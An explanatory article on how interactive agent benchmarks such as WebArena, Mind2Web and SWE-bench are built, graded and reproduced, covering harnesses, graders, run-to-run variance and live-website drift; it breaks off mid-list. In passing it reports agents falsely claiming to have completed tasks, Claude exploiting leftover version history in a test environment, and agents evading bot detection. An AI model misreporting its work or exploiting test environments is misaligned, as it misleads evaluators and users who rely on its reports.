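# Reproducible evaluation of interactive agents: WebArena, Mind2Web, SWE-bench and SWE-agent

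## What an interactive agent benchmark is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Early benchmarks for language models mostly consisted of written questions, and a program compared the model's answers with stored ones. An interactive agent benchmark instead gives the system a task in working software, such as an online shop or a folder of code. The system takes many steps in that software, and a program then checks whether it has completed the task. The system being tested is called an *agent*, which is a language model together with the program that lets it click, type and run commands.

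Four projects recur throughout this field. *Mind2Web*, by Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, each with snapshots of the pages and a record of the actions a person took to complete it. *WebArena*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), has 812 tasks on working websites that testers host on their own computers. *SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), has 2,294 tasks, each based on a bug report or feature request from one of 12 Python projects. A system must change the project's code so that the relevant tests pass. *SWE-agent*, by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), is an agent, not a benchmark, despite its similar name. People usually test it on SWE-bench.

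### One task, from instruction to grade

One WebArena task is to post a question in a forum, asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The forum works like Reddit and holds 127,390 posts on 95 topic boards. The agent starts logged in to a user account.

Before each action, a program gives the model a prompt containing the instruction, the address of the current page, the open browser tabs, the previous action and a text version of the page. In Zhou and colleagues' own experiments, the text version was the accessibility tree, a compact outline that numbers every link, button and text box. The model replies with one action, such as clicking a numbered element or typing words into a box. The program passes the action to the browser and puts the outline of the new page into the next prompt.

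In a successful run, the model might open the list of boards, choose the one for New York, press the button for a new post, type a title and text, and submit. This adds one post to the forum's database. The model then issues a stop command. If it doesn't, the program ends the run after 30 actions, or earlier if the model keeps repeating one action on an unchanged page or produces three invalid actions in a row.

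A short script then scores the result without using the model's reasoning. It finds the address of the newest post, opens that page and extracts the text. It checks that the address contains "/f/nyc", the path of the New York board, and that the text contains "a car in NYC". The task passes only if both checks succeed. The *success rate* is the share of tasks that pass.

The second check is crude. A post that asked "Is a car necessary in New York?" would serve the user well but fail the check, a *false negative*. The check would also pass a post on the right board that advised people never to rent a car in NYC, even though it asks nothing, a *false positive*.

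### The parts and their names

The *environment* is the websites, files and programs that the agent acts on, including their starting state. For the forum, this includes its posts, its accounts and its rules for what happens after a click. WebArena provides each website as a *container*, a packaged copy of software and data that starts in the same state each time. After a run that adds a post, the tester deletes the used container and starts a fresh one from the original package.

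The *harness* is the program that wrote the prompts and stopped the run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the layer between the model and the task that constructs what the model sees, handles its tool calls, checks its outputs and determines when to retry or stop. Many papers call it a scaffold. A model without a harness can only produce text, so every score on an interactive benchmark measures the model and harness together.

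The script that looked up the post is the *grader*. A grader can be code, as here, a set of software tests, or another language model that judges the result. WebArena uses a language model to judge some free-form answers, such as travel times, which an agent could write in several ways. One attempt by one agent at one task is a *run*, and the recorded sequence of observations and actions in it is the *trajectory*. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these a "trial" and a "transcript". It also separates the transcript from the outcome. In its example, an agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

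The word *harness* is used for both grading software and the program around the model. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* uses it in the first sense, for software that starts containers, applies an agent's code changes and runs the tests. Anthropic calls the first an "evaluation harness" and the second an "agent harness". From here on, *harness* means only the program around the model, and software that marks results counts as part of the grader.

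### The same process in symbols

Zhou and colleagues write the environment as E = ⟨S, A, O, T⟩. S is the set of states the websites can be in, A is the set of actions, and O is the set of observations. The transition function T: S × A → S maps a state and an action to the next state. At step t, the agent receives observation oₜ and issues action aₜ. The environment then moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives oₜ₊₁. Textbooks call this a partially observable Markov decision process because the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent sees only part of the state. In the forum task, the state includes the whole database, while the observation is one page.

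The grader is a reward function r(**a**, **s**), where **a** is the sequence of actions and **s** the sequence of states in the run. For the forum task, r looks up the newest post in the last state and returns 1 or 0. In SWE-bench, the state is the contents of a code repository, and r depends only on the final code because the tests run after the agent has finished. The success rate over N tasks is the average reward, (r₁ + … + r_N) / N.

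This describes the environment and the grader but not how the agent works inside. Zhang and colleagues divide the agent into a model, π, and a harness. In slightly changed notation, let hₜ be everything the harness has stored by step t. The harness turns hₜ into a prompt c(hₜ), and the model draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt: aₜ ∼ π(· | c(hₜ)). The harness determines both c and the rules for updating h, so replacing it changes the agent's behaviour even when π stays fixed.

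In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) write the trajectory as a single text, C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ …, where C₁ is the opening prompt, each G is text the model generated, each R is the environment's response, and ⊕ joins them end to end. In the harnesses they studied, all of this text stays in the model's context for the rest of the run.

WebArena's transition function T is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. This is an assumption about the websites and doesn't restrict the agent's policy π. Mind2Web's original test has no working T because its pages are recordings.

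### Why many steps make a different kind of test

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step fails the task, then it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes 70% of seven-step tasks but only 21% of thirty-step tasks. A question-answering test marks each answer separately, so an error on one question doesn't affect the marks for the others.

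Real runs can go better or worse than this formula predicts. An agent can notice a mistake and go back, which helps. But a mistake also changes what the agent sees next, and the evidence suggests that this often hurts. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding. After one failed edit, the chance dropped to 57.2%. Part of that drop must come from selection, since difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time. Still, the pattern fits a GPT-4 run that Zhou and colleagues observed, in which the agent kept typing the same search term into a box until it reached the step limit, although the page outline showed that the box already contained the term.

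*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a manual reading of annotated failures on three other agent benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, roughly 20% to 48% of the failures resembled an agent repeating its own earlier mistakes until the run collapsed. These figures are rough because readers can disagree about whether a given step was wrong. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that 79% of the small model Qwen3-8B's trajectories contained at least one error on one multi-step tool-use benchmark, and 96% did on another. Later steps repaired under a fifth of those trajectories. Larger models presumably recover more often, but any agent on a long task needs some ability to recover, which a test made of single questions can't measure.

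A task with many steps also has many correct routes. The forum agent could browse to the New York board, search for it, or type its address directly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that success on the web depends on keeping to the goal across such choices, not on reproducing one fixed sequence of clicks. A grader that compared the agent's clicks with a stored list would reject good runs. WebArena's grader therefore inspects the resulting state. SWE-bench's grader runs tests, so it can accept a repair that looks nothing like the one the project's developers wrote. Anthropic likewise advises people who build their own tests to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

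Grading the outcome rather than the path still depends on the designer's guesses about what success looks like. In one flight-booking task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader failed it. Ignoring the path can also miss bad behavior. An agent that spammed five other boards before posting on the right one would pass the forum task, because the script checks only the newest post.

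### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Zhou and colleagues call WebArena reproducible, and SWE-bench uses the same word for its containers. In both cases, it means that the environment starts in the same state for everyone. A leaderboard reader probably also expects that a repeated run would give a similar score, or that another team would reach the same conclusion about which agent is better.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that scientific fields use "reproducible" in inconsistent and even opposite ways. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) summarises one proposed remedy, which separates methods reproducibility (enough detail to repeat the procedure exactly), results reproducibility (the same results from a close repetition) and inferential reproducibility (the same scientific conclusion).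 Gundersen's *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) makes a similar distinction for machine learning between an experiment's raw outcome, its analysis and its interpretation. For an agent benchmark, the outcome would be the trajectories and their grades, the analysis would be the success rate, and the interpretation would be a claim such as "agent A is better than agent B".

Methods reproducibility requires a common starting state, along with the same harness, prompts and model settings. A common starting state takes some care to achieve. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier runs had left in the environment. Outsiders may also struggle to confirm that they have the same environment. Moghadasi (2026) examined eight well-known agent benchmark papers in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose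 About Themselves*. None fully disclosed a container package with an identifier computed from its contents, which would let a second team verify its copy. This was a small pilot audit of what the papers state, and some developers may publish their packages elsewhere.

An agent's score can vary between runs even when the environment is reset perfectly. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. The success rate of one agent, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. This happened even though they had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero, which in theory makes the output identical every time. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way a server groups requests can still change which word the model picks when it rates two almost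 equally likely. One changed word can change a command, its output and everything that follows. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text.

The grader can also add variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of an unchanged set-up on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of tool use, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. There, a language model writes new marking criteria for each evaluation and then applies them, so it could judge two runs by different standards. A stable average can also hide changes in individual results. Across six runs of SWE-agent, Yang and colleagues found that the overall score changed little while individual tasks switched between solved and unsolved.

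Two teams can get similar scores and still disagree about which agent is better. Suppose two agents have true success rates of 31% and 33%, and single-run scores vary around those rates with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, which is typical in Bjarnason and colleagues' data. If the variation is roughly normal and independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and a team that runs each agent once will rank them in the wrong order about 17% of the time. More runs reduce that risk, but they do not help when two teams use the same models in different harnesses, which Zhang and colleagues report can reverse a ranking.

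Scores can agree and still be wrong. The National Academies illustrate the difference with arrows that land close together in the outer ring of a target. The forum grader would reject "Is a car necessary in New York?" on every run, for every team. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After the faults were fixed, the same model scored 95% with a less restrictive harness.

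## Mind2Web: recorded web pages and live websites

Websites change, so it is hard to give two agents the same test a year apart. Mind2Web avoids this problem by using stored pages and recorded human actions, and it scores an agent on whether it makes the same choices as the person. This test takes few resources to run and is exactly repeatable, but it can mark a valid action as wrong because the person chose a different one. Several groups have since run the tasks on live websites, where an agent can take any route but the test changes as the websites do.

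### How people recorded the tasks

Deng and colleagues started from five broad areas (travel, shopping, services, entertainment and information), split them into 31 narrower domains and picked three to five sites popular in the US for each domain. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then invented tasks for those sites. To give the workers ideas, the researchers had ChatGPT write 50 sample tasks per site and showed them ten at a time, with instructions not to copy them. Each task had to state a goal without listing the steps.

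The workers then demonstrated the tasks the researchers had accepted. Before recording, a worker explored the site, closed any pop-ups and cleared any CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep out bots. For each recorded step, the worker clicked on an element of the page. The recording tool highlighted the element without passing the click to the page, and the worker then chose what to do with it. The final dataset has three kinds of action: clicking, typing text and selecting an option from a menu. Hovering and pressing Enter count as clicks. For actions that would affect other people, such as posting a comment or booking an appointment, workers used a fake click, which the tool recorded but did not carry out.

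The researchers checked all 2,411 recordings. They threw out 61, reworded the task in 390 and cut unnecessary steps from 187. The remaining tasks take 7.3 actions on average, and the average page has 1,135 elements to choose from.

In the standard test, the agent receives the task, one recorded page and the list of earlier actions, and has to name the next action. There are three test sets, which differ in how unfamiliar the material is to a model trained on the other 1,009 tasks:

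- *Cross-task* has 252 new tasks on websites that also appear in the training data.
- *Cross-website* has 177 tasks on new websites from familiar areas. The original wording leaves it unclear whether that means ten sites in total or ten per area. *Synapse* (2023), which tested another agent on the same data, takes it as ten in total.
- *Cross-domain* has 912 tasks from two whole areas, information and services, that the training data leaves out.

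The site counts that Deng and colleagues give for these sets add up to more than 137, so at least one of them must be wrong. The task counts add up to the stated total.

### How the scoring works

*Element accuracy* is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element. Several elements are usually acceptable, since a button and the text inside it react to the same click. The scoring program therefore finds the recorded element or, if that isn't clickable, the nearest clickable element that contains it. It accepts this element and every visible element inside its box.

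*Operation F1* measures how well the predicted operation, including any typed text, overlaps with the recorded one. If the recorded operation is TYPE "New York City" and the agent predicts TYPE "New York", all three of the agent's words are in the record (precision 1), but they cover only three of its four words (recall 0.75). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.86. For a plain click, it is either 1 or 0.

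A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are right, so the "New York" answer fails despite its 0.86. A task succeeds only if every step does. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if step j of task i succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let task i have nᵢ steps. Over N tasks:

step success = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ

task success = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ xᵢⱼ

The first formula averages within each task before averaging across tasks, so a three-step task counts as much as a fourteen-step one. The scoring program also evaluates each step separately. Before each step, it gives the agent the recorded history regardless of what the agent chose earlier, so a mistake at step two has no effect on step three.

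### MindAct, the 2023 baseline

A page with a thousand elements was too long or too expensive for the language models of 2023 to process, so Deng and colleagues' agent, MindAct, works in two stages. After simple rules remove about half the elements, DeBERTa, a small model with 86 million parameters, scores the rest against the task and the previous actions, and MindAct keeps the best 50. A larger model then chooses from these in groups of five, presented as multiple-choice questions with a "none of the above" option. MindAct regroups the chosen elements and repeats the questions until one element is left or the model has rejected them all. The larger model also chooses the operation to perform on the element.

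The larger model could choose the right element only when the first stage ranked it among the best 50. This happened at 88.9% of steps on the cross-task set and at about 85% on the other two sets.

With Flan-T5 XL, the largest model trained for the second stage, MindAct got 52.0% of steps right on the cross-task set and just under 40% on the other two. GPT-4, which had no training on the data and saw only three examples in its prompt, got 36.2%, 30.1% and 26.4%. The budget limited its test to a sample of 50 tasks per set, and it completed one task in each sample. GPT-3.5 did much worse, partly because it kept choosing "none of the above". These scores are dated, but they show that a model can get more than a third of steps right and still complete very few tasks.

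### A correct route that fails

One recorded task is to compare fare types for one adult flying from Springfield, Illinois, to Austin on April 29, 2023. The worker typed SPRINGFIELD into the departure box and clicked the suggested airport, then did the same with AUSTIN in the destination box.

Suppose an agent tries to fill in the destination first, which would lead to the same search. At step one it picks the destination box, but the record has the departure box, so the step fails. The scoring program moves on to the second recorded page, where SPRINGFIELD is already in the departure box, and lists that as the agent's previous action. The agent then clicks the suggested airport and, at step three, types AUSTIN, both of which match the record. If the full record has eight actions and the agent matches the other seven, its step success is 87.5% and its task success is zero. The agent's plan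 would have worked, but it fails the task because the recording has no page on which to carry out that plan.

Deng and colleagues list this among the limitations of their test. Smaller mismatches also count as errors. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a web agent that was marked wrong for clicking on a text box before typing in it, because the correct action in Mind2Web was to type straight away. It also lost marks for choosing elements nested inside the recorded ones that did the same thing, so the rule for equivalent elements evidently misses some.

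### What step scores hide

With the average 7.3 actions as n, the formula pⁿ for a task of n steps puts task success at step success to the power of 7.3. For MindAct with Flan-T5 XL, the comparison looks like this:

| Test set | Step success | Step success to the power 7.3 | Reported task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 52.0% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Cross-website | 38.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Cross-domain | 39.6% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

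The agent had a step score of 52% but completed only 13 of 252 tasks. The formula also underestimates the task success rate, by a factor of about 6 in the first row and about 50 in the second.

Part of the reason is that tasks differ in length. If half the tasks had three actions and half had twelve, the mean would be 7.5, close to the real one, but an agent with 52% per step would complete 7% of them, nearly all from the short half. Mistakes probably also cluster on difficult sites, which leaves more of the easy tasks free of errors. (The 7.3 is an average over the whole dataset, so individual test sets may differ a little.)

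A step score is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks an agent can finish. Between the first two rows, step success falls by 13 points while task success barely changes. An agent with a higher step score can even finish fewer tasks. On the cross-task set, the next smaller Flan-T5 had a step success of 50.3%, 1.7 points below the larger model's, but completed 18 tasks to the larger model's 13. The five-task difference could be luck, but the larger model's small lead in step success is weak evidence too.

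The recorded history raises the step score because the agent's earlier mistakes don't carry over into later steps. It doesn't raise task success, because an agent that matches every action would have produced the same history itself. Task success is mainly lowered by the false negatives, so it is roughly a lower bound on what the agent could have done on the site as it was in 2023.

### Back to live websites

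An agent that uses the real site isn't limited to recorded pages, but there is no recorded answer to compare its work with. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks for "key nodes", the points that any successful route has to pass, instead of the full route. For finding top-rated upcoming adventure movies on Rotten Tomatoes, the key nodes are reaching the page of coming releases, filtering by genre and sorting by popularity. The agent can filter and sort in either order. Where possible, *WebCanvas* checks the page's address, which is less likely to change in a redesign than the position of a button.

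They applied this to 542 Mind2Web tasks and called the result Mind2Web-Live. Their best agent, built on GPT-4, passed 48.8% of the key nodes and completed 23.1% of the tasks in the test set. They also compared recorded and live testing on 40 tasks. On recordings, MindAct was well ahead, with 44.3% step success against 28.4% for GPT-4 and 15.5% for GPT-3.5. On live sites, MindAct came last, passing 25.5% of key nodes against 41.1% for GPT-4 and 35.4% for GPT-3.5. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests use different measures and MindAct completed three live tasks while the other two completed four each. Still, MindAct had trained on Mind2Web recordings, which very likely helped it more on recordings than elsewhere.

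Tasks on live websites also go out of date. Pan and colleagues tried 780 Mind2Web tasks about a year after the dataset's release and found that 96 (12%) were no longer possible. They had left out tasks that mention particular dates or times, so tasks in the full dataset probably expired at a higher rate. Over the next three months, seven of their 542 repaired tasks expired and the recorded route changed for another eleven.

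Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found a much higher figure: 47% of 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks were either invalid or had an outdated recorded route. Outdated routes matter for anyone who replays the recordings, but many of those tasks may still be possible by another route. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) combine these two groups when they write in *WebForge* that nearly half of Mind2Web's tasks became outdated within two years.

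The tester's location also affects the results. Pan and colleagues ran one GPT-3.5 agent from three countries, and it completed 16.5% of tasks from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. Three runs from the United States had a standard deviation of 2 points, so the British result is unlikely to be due to chance. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) gives some likely reasons for such differences. The sports site ESPN may show or hide whole sports depending on the visitor's region, and sites in the European Union have to ask for consent to cookies.

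Akkil and colleagues report that Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary now show CAPTCHAs to suspected bots or refuse them access, so a score on live websites partly measures whether an agent can get in. In a post about its own results, the company Browser Use lists "the stealthiest browser infrastructure" among its improvements. Avoiding bot detection is useful to its customers, but it is little evidence of how well the model can do a task such as booking a flight.

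Finally, prices, stock and page designs change on the company's servers, where a tester can't reset them. Pan and colleagues still treat the live web as deterministic, as Zhou and colleagues do for WebArena. That holds only if the state includes everything on those servers, in which case no two runs will start from the same state.

### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues built the best-known live version, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They kept 167 original Mind2Web tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks and sites that block bots. Tasks that took a person at most five steps count as easy, those that took six to ten as medium, and those that took eleven or more as hard.

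They ran six agents, starting each task on a given website and telling the agent not to use Google. At least two people graded every run from the actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also built an automatic grader, WebJudge, to see how far it could replace people. Success rates in percent:

| Agent | People | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
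| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 59.7 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | 39.8 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | 40.1 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 35.8 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 27.0 | 34.7 |

SeeAct dates from early 2024, and three of the newer agents failed to beat it. The comparison is fair for Browser Use and Agent-E, which used the same model as SeeAct, GPT-4o, and the same limit of 25 steps. Of the top two agents, Claude 3.7 could take 50 steps, and some of Operator's runs went past 100 screenshots. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, so a 25-step limit would have stopped it on many tasks that took a person ten steps. Some of Operator's lead may come from being allowed more steps, but the older agents often spent their extra steps repeating themselves, so a higher limit might not have helped them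 much.

WebJudge is a language model that grades an agent's work in three stages. It first lists the task's requirements. It then describes every screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those rated 3 or higher. Finally, it uses the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions to judge whether the agent succeeded. Xue and colleagues left out the agent's final answer because agents often claim things that didn't happen, and earlier automatic graders had accepted those claims. WebJudge therefore can't directly check whether the agent reported the right fact to the user.

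With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. Its success rates were off by only 3.8 points on average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For Operator, 83.7% agreement means about 49 wrong verdicts in 300, yet the score was only 3 points, or nine tasks, too low. That implies about 29 false negatives and 20 false positives. WebJudge was stricter than people on all six agents with o4-mini and more lenient on all six with GPT-4o, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which model judged the runs.

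WebJudge's instructions also restrict how an agent may complete a task. If a task asks for the cheapest item, the agent generally has to use the site's sort function. If it types all the requirements into the search box instead, the run fails, even if the results happen to be right. This rule makes sense because a search box doesn't guarantee results that meet the requirements, but it brings back a little of the route-matching that live testing was meant to remove.

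### The gap from earlier claims, and a stricter rerun

These results were surprising in 2025 because several of the same agents had reported scores close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older live benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 websites. The reported scores were 89% for Browser Use and 87% for Operator.

Easier tasks explain a good part of the gap. Xue and colleagues wrote a trivial agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web. Lenient grading explains some more. Akkil and colleagues found that Browser Use had removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were just difficult. Browser Use had also checked by hand only the runs that its automatic grader marked as failed or unknown, so the check could correct false negatives but not false positives.

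Akkil and colleagues had two people go through all 643 WebVoyager tasks, and they also compared eleven published evaluations. Seven left out both where the agent ran and what happened when it met a CAPTCHA, and two more left out one of these. Over 75 tasks had fixed dates that had since passed, and the teams moved the dates forward in different ways. The choice of date matters because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. One company changed a task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars. About 15% of the tasks, such as looking up the men's 100-meter record, hardly needed a browser.

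Their replacement, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks and fixes these choices in advance:

- Every task names the website, and finding the answer elsewhere counts as failure.
- A script fills in dates relative to the day of the test, for example a hotel stay that starts in 20 days.
- "Open now" becomes "open at 10.00AM", so the answer no longer depends on the hour of the test.
- A person may solve a CAPTCHA on a site the task needs, and the tester may repeat a run after an outage. The agent gets no second try after its own mistakes or bugs.
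- Two people grade each run against written criteria, and testers should use a US internet address.

The two graders agreed on 95.9% of judgments. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Its times ranged from 29 seconds to nearly 23 minutes.

The new version also drops easy tasks, adds harder ones and forbids switching websites, so the 18-point gap between its 68.6% and OpenAI's 87% doesn't show that OpenAI inflated its score. Most of the team works at Emergence AI, which makes the rival Agent-E. The rerun does show that Operator's success depends heavily on the site, and that a live test can have rules clear enough for two graders to nearly always agree.

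### Scores in 2026, and who graded them

Scores on Online-Mind2Web rose fast. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model scored 92.8% using only screenshots, up from 70.9% for the agent in the company's Atlas browser. By mid-April 2026, the top entry on Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, which tracks published results, was Browser Use's cloud agent with 97.0%.

These scores came from different graders. Browser Use built its own, an agent running on Anthropic's software kit. According to Browser Use, OpenAI published neither its grader nor its task-by-task results. Even for public runs, reported scores can differ. For an agent called ABP, running on Claude Opus 4.6, Steel.dev lists 90.5% and Browser Use lists 86%.

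The clearest evidence of how much the grader matters comes from Yutori, a company that reported scores from both human graders and WebJudge. According to Steel.dev, Yutori's own agent, Navigator, scored 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with WebJudge. Claude 4.0 scored 61.0% with human graders and 47.7% with WebJudge, while Claude 4.5 scored 55.0% and 59.3%. Claude 4.0 therefore ranks above Claude 4.5 with human graders but below it with WebJudge.

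A Princeton University leaderboard, also called *Online Mind2Web*, lists much lower scores. Its best result is 42.3%, for SeeAct with GPT-5, a model from August 2025. The scores are lower partly because the models are older, since Princeton has stopped adding new ones. Age can't explain the gap for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored at most 40.0% there but 61.0% with Yutori's human graders. The harness and the grading could both contribute to that gap.

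Research papers also vary the evaluation. *FocusMem* (2026) runs WebJudge on Gemini 3.1 Pro, counts a run as failed if it hasn't stopped by itself within 15 steps, and excludes inaccessible tasks. *StructAgent* (2026) uses a smaller open model as the judge and reports that it agreed with people on 86.0% of 150 runs. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains Online-Mind2Web, asks everyone to run WebJudge on o4-mini and keeps separate tables for human and automatic grading. It has outsourced the human grading, which Careerflow offers through *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, with several graders per run and a further check of disputed cases.

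Agents have improved a great deal since Operator scored 61.3%. But an agent that scores 97% fails only nine of the 300 tasks, while an automatic judge that agrees with human graders 85% of the time gets about 45 verdicts wrong. Online-Mind2Web can no longer rank the best agents without human graders, and even human grading may not be enough.

One approach is to set harder tasks. *Mind2Web 2*, by Gou, Huang and colleagues (2025), uses research questions that require an agent to browse many pages, combine what it finds and answer with citations. Its 130 tasks took over 1,000 hours of human work, or nearly eight hours each. By comparison, workers on the original Mind2Web earned 80 cents per approved task, at an estimated rate of about $10 an hour. Answers in *Mind2Web 2* are long and depend on current information, so they can't be checked against a fixed key, and an agent grades them.

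### Recordings or live sites

Recordings are still useful because every agent is tested on identical pages, a run costs little, no real website is affected, and developers can see the exact step where an agent made a wrong choice. A developer can use them to check whether a new version is better at finding the right button. The results don't show whether an agent can complete half of people's tasks on the web.

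A live test is much better evidence for that kind of claim, but only for the sites it used and the weeks when it ran. Two agents can be compared fairly if one team runs both in the same period, from the same place and with the same graders, because changes to the sites then affect both about equally. Comparing a new agent's score with one from last year is much weaker evidence, because the sites may have changed and so may the tasks, since Xue and colleagues replace expired tasks with others of similar difficulty. Live tests also have to leave out some of the most useful tasks. Pan and colleagues excluded any that need a login or can't be undone, whereas a Mind2Web worker could at least record a fake click on the last button.

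Yuan and colleagues try to combine the repeatability of recorded pages with the realism of live websites by having AI agents build small websites from scratch, complete with pop-up ads, cookie notices and slow loading. Each site is a set of files that opens in a browser and starts the same way every time. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed an automatic check that they were solvable, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 75.9% of them. How realistic a site is depends on what the agents that build it include. The older alternative is for people to build and host full working websites, as WebArena does.

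## WebArena: self-hosted websites that can be reset

A team that tests on WebArena runs its own copies of whole websites. The agent can take any route through them, as on the live web, but no outside company can redesign a page, sell the last item or block the agent as a bot. Zhou and colleagues built the copies from open-source site software, filled them with data from real websites and packaged each one so that testers can reset it to its starting state. This removes most of the drift that affects live tests. Runs still vary somewhat, and the copies lack the pop-ups, outages and other problems of the live web.

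### The sites and their data

The researchers chose which kinds of site to copy by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. Four categories stood out: shopping, forums, code hosting and the pages used to manage an online shop. They also added a map as a tool. The task counts below come from *WebOperator* (2025), which tested a later agent on the full set.

| Site | Software | Contents | Tasks |
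|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products in over 300 categories | 187 |
| Shop management | Magento's admin pages | Magento's official sample data | 182 |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories, over 1,000 contributors | 180 |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States | 109 |
| Forum | Postmill | Posts and comments from 661,781 users | 106 |
| Several sites at once | | | 48 |

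Agents can also use an offline copy of English Wikipedia from May 2023, user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad. The team included forum boards about northeastern US cities so that a task could use both the forum and the map.

Each site has a user account with an existing history, and a saved cookie logs the agent in. The shop's customer has placed more than 35 orders over two years, and the GitLab user maintains several popular projects and a few private ones. Without this history, a task such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo would have no answer.

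Each container includes the site's code, its database and all the other software it needs. Replacing a used container with a fresh one takes between a few seconds and a minute.

### What the agent sees and does

The tester can show the agent each page as HTML code, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is the numbered outline that Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments. The tester can also limit the content to what would fit in the browser window, which helps models that can't process a long page.

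The actions imitate a keyboard and mouse. An agent can click, hover, type and press key combinations. It can also open, close and switch tabs, go to an address, or move back and forward. It can point at an element by its screen coordinates or by its number in the outline. If the outline lists an "Add to Cart" button as 1582, the action is `click [1582]`. Numbers let the agent choose from a list instead of judging where the button is on the screen.

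Whether the accessibility tree or screenshots work better depends on the site. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, ran one simple agent with several views of the page. On 104 WebArena forum tasks, the model Qwen3-VL-235B completed 26.9% with the accessibility tree and 19.2% with screenshots alone. On 224 tasks from the classified-ads site of VisualWebArena, a follow-up benchmark whose tasks depend on images, it completed 17.4% with the tree and 25.0% with screenshots. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks in all, and Yuan and colleagues report a 16.4% success rate for its early GPT-4 baseline, which saw screenshots with numbered elements.

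### From 241 templates to 812 tasks

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves. Each task had to take more than one or two actions, and they encouraged each other to add constraints to make it less ordinary. They then turned the wording into a template with blanks. For example, "Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" became a template with two blanks for site names, which could also be filled to request a GitLab account that matches the shop account. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks, an average of about 3.4 per template.

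Tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. Copying one named repository to the user's account takes a few clicks, but another version of the same task requires copying every repository that belongs to Facebook. GPT-4 solved every version of only four of the 61 templates on which a GPT model had succeeded at least once.

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and tasks from the same template have much in common, so they are weaker evidence than 812 unrelated tasks would be. If a developer teaches an agent how to use one awkward menu, the agent may then pass several tasks it used to fail.

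### Grading an answer and grading a change

One information task asks the agent to compare the walking and driving times between AMC Waterfront and Randyland, two places in the Pittsburgh area. The agent looks up both routes on the map and stops with a written answer. The stored answers are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min", and the original grader has three ways to compare an answer with a stored one:

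- *Exact match* requires identical text. It suits a question such as which customer has cancelled the most orders, where the stored answer is "Samantha Jones". A full sentence containing her name would fail.
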